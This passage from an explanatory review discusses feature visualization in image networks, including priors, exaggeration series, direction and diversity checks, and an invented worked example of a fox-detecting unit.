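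The trained generator's images looked plausible, but their vectors were much further from the target than an existing photograph's vector was. Conversely, when Shirahama and colleagues set CLIP's vector for a photograph of a gray fox as the target, the steered model produced an image whose vector was very close to it, but viewers couldn't recognize a fox in the image. A picture's realism is therefore a poor guide to how well it matches the target. The steered search is also slow, taking about two and a half hours per image on the graphics card they used.

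Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, apply feature visualization to Stable Diffusion's internals. They generate an image with the chosen feature turned up, then start the search from that image. When they started from noise instead, every search they tried ended in noise.

Their results show that the strength of a response is a poor guide to a picture's quality. One channel reached 14.3, when the usual range is 3 to 5, but its pictures were a jumble of eyes, paws, feathers and fur. A feature from a sparse autoencoder reached 10.6, when the usual maximum is 3 to 4, and its pictures consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. The images that activated this feature during normal use had little in common except a diagonal composition, which would have been easy to miss without the synthetic pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the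 results by eye and covered only the first 30 channels and features of one layer.

### Separating the prior from the network

A strong prior makes an image plausible partly by adding things the target doesn't require. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs' snouts. A generator trained on photographs will rarely draw a snout by itself, so the picture may show a whole husky in the snow, with everything but the snout coming from the generator. Fel and colleagues avoid generators because they think it's impossible to separate what the generator adds from what the unit responds to, and *VITAL* raises the same concern. Complete separation may well be impossible, but some comparisons can expose particular additions.

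One check is to change the target while keeping the prior and the random starting noise the same. Szokalski and Modrzejewski did this while choosing their settings. A house-like shape appeared when they amplified one channel, but it also appeared for unrelated channels with the same starting noise, so it wasn't evidence of what the first channel represents.

The opposite comparison keeps the target and changes the prior, as Wang and Ponce did in neuroscience by searching with both a texture generator and an object generator. Whatever appears with both priors is more likely to come from the neuron or network. Changing the settings until the picture looks right provides no such evidence. One of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's features produced a muddy texture with weak random transformations and cables with stronger ones. The cables matched images that activated the feature, which is better evidence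 than the picture becoming clearer.

A researcher can also replace the network's learned weights with random ones. *Feature Accentuation* did this using a photograph of a junco (a small bird) and four bird categories. As more layers became random, the search first pushed the image toward seemingly arbitrary targets and then stopped changing it. If birdlike details had kept appearing, they would probably have come from the photograph or the prior.

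Researchers can also remove part of the finished picture and measure the response again. If painting out the husky's body leaves the response unchanged, the unit didn't need the body. Researchers have covered parts of photographs in this way, but using the method to separate what comes from the prior from what comes from the network is mostly a proposal.

Sometimes a visualization misleads because of what the researcher chose to exaggerate. *Feature Accentuation* describes an iguana photograph that strongly lowers a network's "school bus" score. Raising that score by optimization adds bus-like details, and a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. The paper proposes showing the changes only in areas that already mattered to the response, judged against many other photographs. For the iguana photograph, this should leave few or no visible changes.

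### A graded series and the direction it follows

In the face experiments, anti-caricatures helped show whether an effect depended on the direction of a distortion or just its size. A similar series for a network would multiply the difference between the photograph's activation and the average activation by factors such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The researcher would then search for an image whose activation matches each resulting target, minimizing the squared distance so that the search doesn't overshoot.

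Comparing images made at different exaggeration factors detects content that appears only because of the exaggeration. If pointed ears fade at a factor of 0.5 and grow at 1.5, they are probably part of what distinguishes the photograph. If a net-like texture first appears at 2, it is probably a by-product of the exaggeration. The image at factor 1 is a control because it uses the same prior without exaggeration, so any oddity in it must have another cause.

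Shirahama and colleagues come closest to such a series. They multiplied CLIP's vectors for three photographs by 0.8, 1 and 1.2, and the vector of each generated image was within about 8 degrees of the requested direction. However, they measured the vectors from zero and used the series to test their generator, not to check a caricature. *Feature Accentuation* shows pictures for a range of λ values, but these run only from the photograph toward more exaggeration. A series that starts from the average and includes both reduced and exaggerated responses seems to be only a proposal so far.

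Each image in a series also needs a check of its direction, because the search can replace the requested mix with something easier, as Reinbold and Westermann's 45-degree errors show. The check takes little computation. It only requires running the finished image through the network and calculating the angle between its vector and the target, both measured from the same reference point.

A large angle can also indicate that no image is likely to match the target. CLIP places captions and images in different regions of the same space. When Shirahama and colleagues used caption vectors as targets, the vectors of the generated images were about 53 degrees away on average. Shortening the caption vectors to the typical length of an image vector reduced the angle only to about 49 degrees, so excessive length wasn't the main problem.

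Gaziv and colleagues ran a comparable check on living neurons. They designed image changes to shift the activity of about ten recording sites in a chosen direction, then measured the shift along that direction and at right angles to it. The shift in the chosen direction averaged 2.7 standard deviations of the sites' ordinary activity, about 2.5 times the shift at right angles after adjusting for the number of sites. Their model had predicted a larger and more precise effect. Someone who checks an image only on a model of the brain may therefore overestimate how well it works on the brain itself.

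### Several images and similar photographs

A picture can have the right direction and still contain accidental details. Making several different images for the same target helps reveal them. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) uses complex cells in the visual cortex to illustrate the problem. These cells respond to stripes of a certain width and angle, wherever the light and dark bands fall. In one model of such a cell, every position produces at least 80 percent of the maximum response, but one produces a slightly stronger response than the rest. Activation maximization keeps finding that position, so the picture looks the same as one for a cell that responds only to that position.

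In an example from Cadena and colleagues, four of six searches ended at the same image even though they started from different noise. The researchers therefore optimized a whole set of images at once and rewarded the distance between the two most similar ones. Rewarding the average distance would have been less effective, because the images could then have split into two groups at opposite positions, with all the images in each group identical.

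They applied this to all 256 units in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. They could increase the smallest distance between images twofold to a hundredfold while keeping the average response above 90 percent of its maximum. A network with random weights allowed much less variety, so VGG-19's tolerance for variation was mostly learned. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle, on a lighter background of any color. A single image would have shown a particular angle and background color, although the unit's response didn't depend on either.

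The final check is to search for photographs with activations similar to the picture's. This detects pictures that accurately show an extreme response but are uninformative about ordinary inputs. The activations should be similar across the whole vector, because two images can activate the same unit for different reasons. Ponce and colleagues did something similar when they used AlexNet to find photographs resembling their synthetic images and then showed those photographs to the same neurons.

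Similar photographs may be hard to find. In the CLIP experiments of Shirahama and colleagues, every generated image was closer to its target than the nearest other photograph in a large collection. A poor match may therefore mean only that the collection is too small. But if the nearest photographs are much further from an exaggerated picture than from the picture at factor 1, the exaggeration has probably gone outside the ordinary range.

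### The checks applied to an invented unit

In this invented example, a unit adds up three inputs, for pointed ears, orange fur and a net-like texture, each measured as a difference from its average. A fox photograph gives (3, 1, 0), so the unit's response is 4 above average. A researcher requests five versions of this response and records what the finished images produce.

| Factor | Requested inputs | Achieved inputs | Unit's response | Angle from request |
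|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 2 | 0° |
| 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 0° |
| 1.5 | (4.5, 1.5, 0) | (4.3, 1.7, 0) | 6 | 3° |
| 2 | (6, 2, 0) | (5, 2, 1) | 8 | 11° |
| 3 | (9, 3, 0) | (5, 2, 5) | 12 | 43° |

The unit's response alone doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises exactly as requested. The unit's inputs show that the ears and fur stop growing after a factor of 2. The whole increase in the response from 8 to 12 comes from the texture, which contributed nothing to the response to the photograph.

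The researcher then makes three more images at a factor of 1.5, with a reward for variety. Their inputs are (5.2, 0.3, 0), (4.6, 1.1, 0) and (5, 0.5, 0), and each produces a response of at least 5.5. Every image has prominent ears, but two have hardly any orange fur. A viewer who saw only the original picture might have thought the color was essential.

Next, the researcher searches a large collection of photographs. The strongest response in the collection is 7, so the images at factors of 2 and 3 produce responses beyond the range of ordinary inputs. Forty photographs have a mix of inputs within 10 degrees of the image at 1.5, and most of them show foxes or cats. No photograph in the collection has a mix within 30 degrees of the image at 3.

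The pictures also have a snowy background at every factor, including 0.5. The same snow appears when the researcher uses the same generator and starting noise for a unit that detects teapots, and painting it out barely changes either unit's response. The snow therefore comes from the generator. By contrast, removing the texture from the image at factor 3 lowers the response from 12 to 7, so the texture does activate the unit, although it plays no part in the unit's response to the fox photograph.

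The most useful image to publish would be the one at 1.5, next to the one at 1, with a caption explaining that the fur color can vary and the snow is irrelevant. The image at 3 would be worth publishing only as evidence that the texture can activate the unit.
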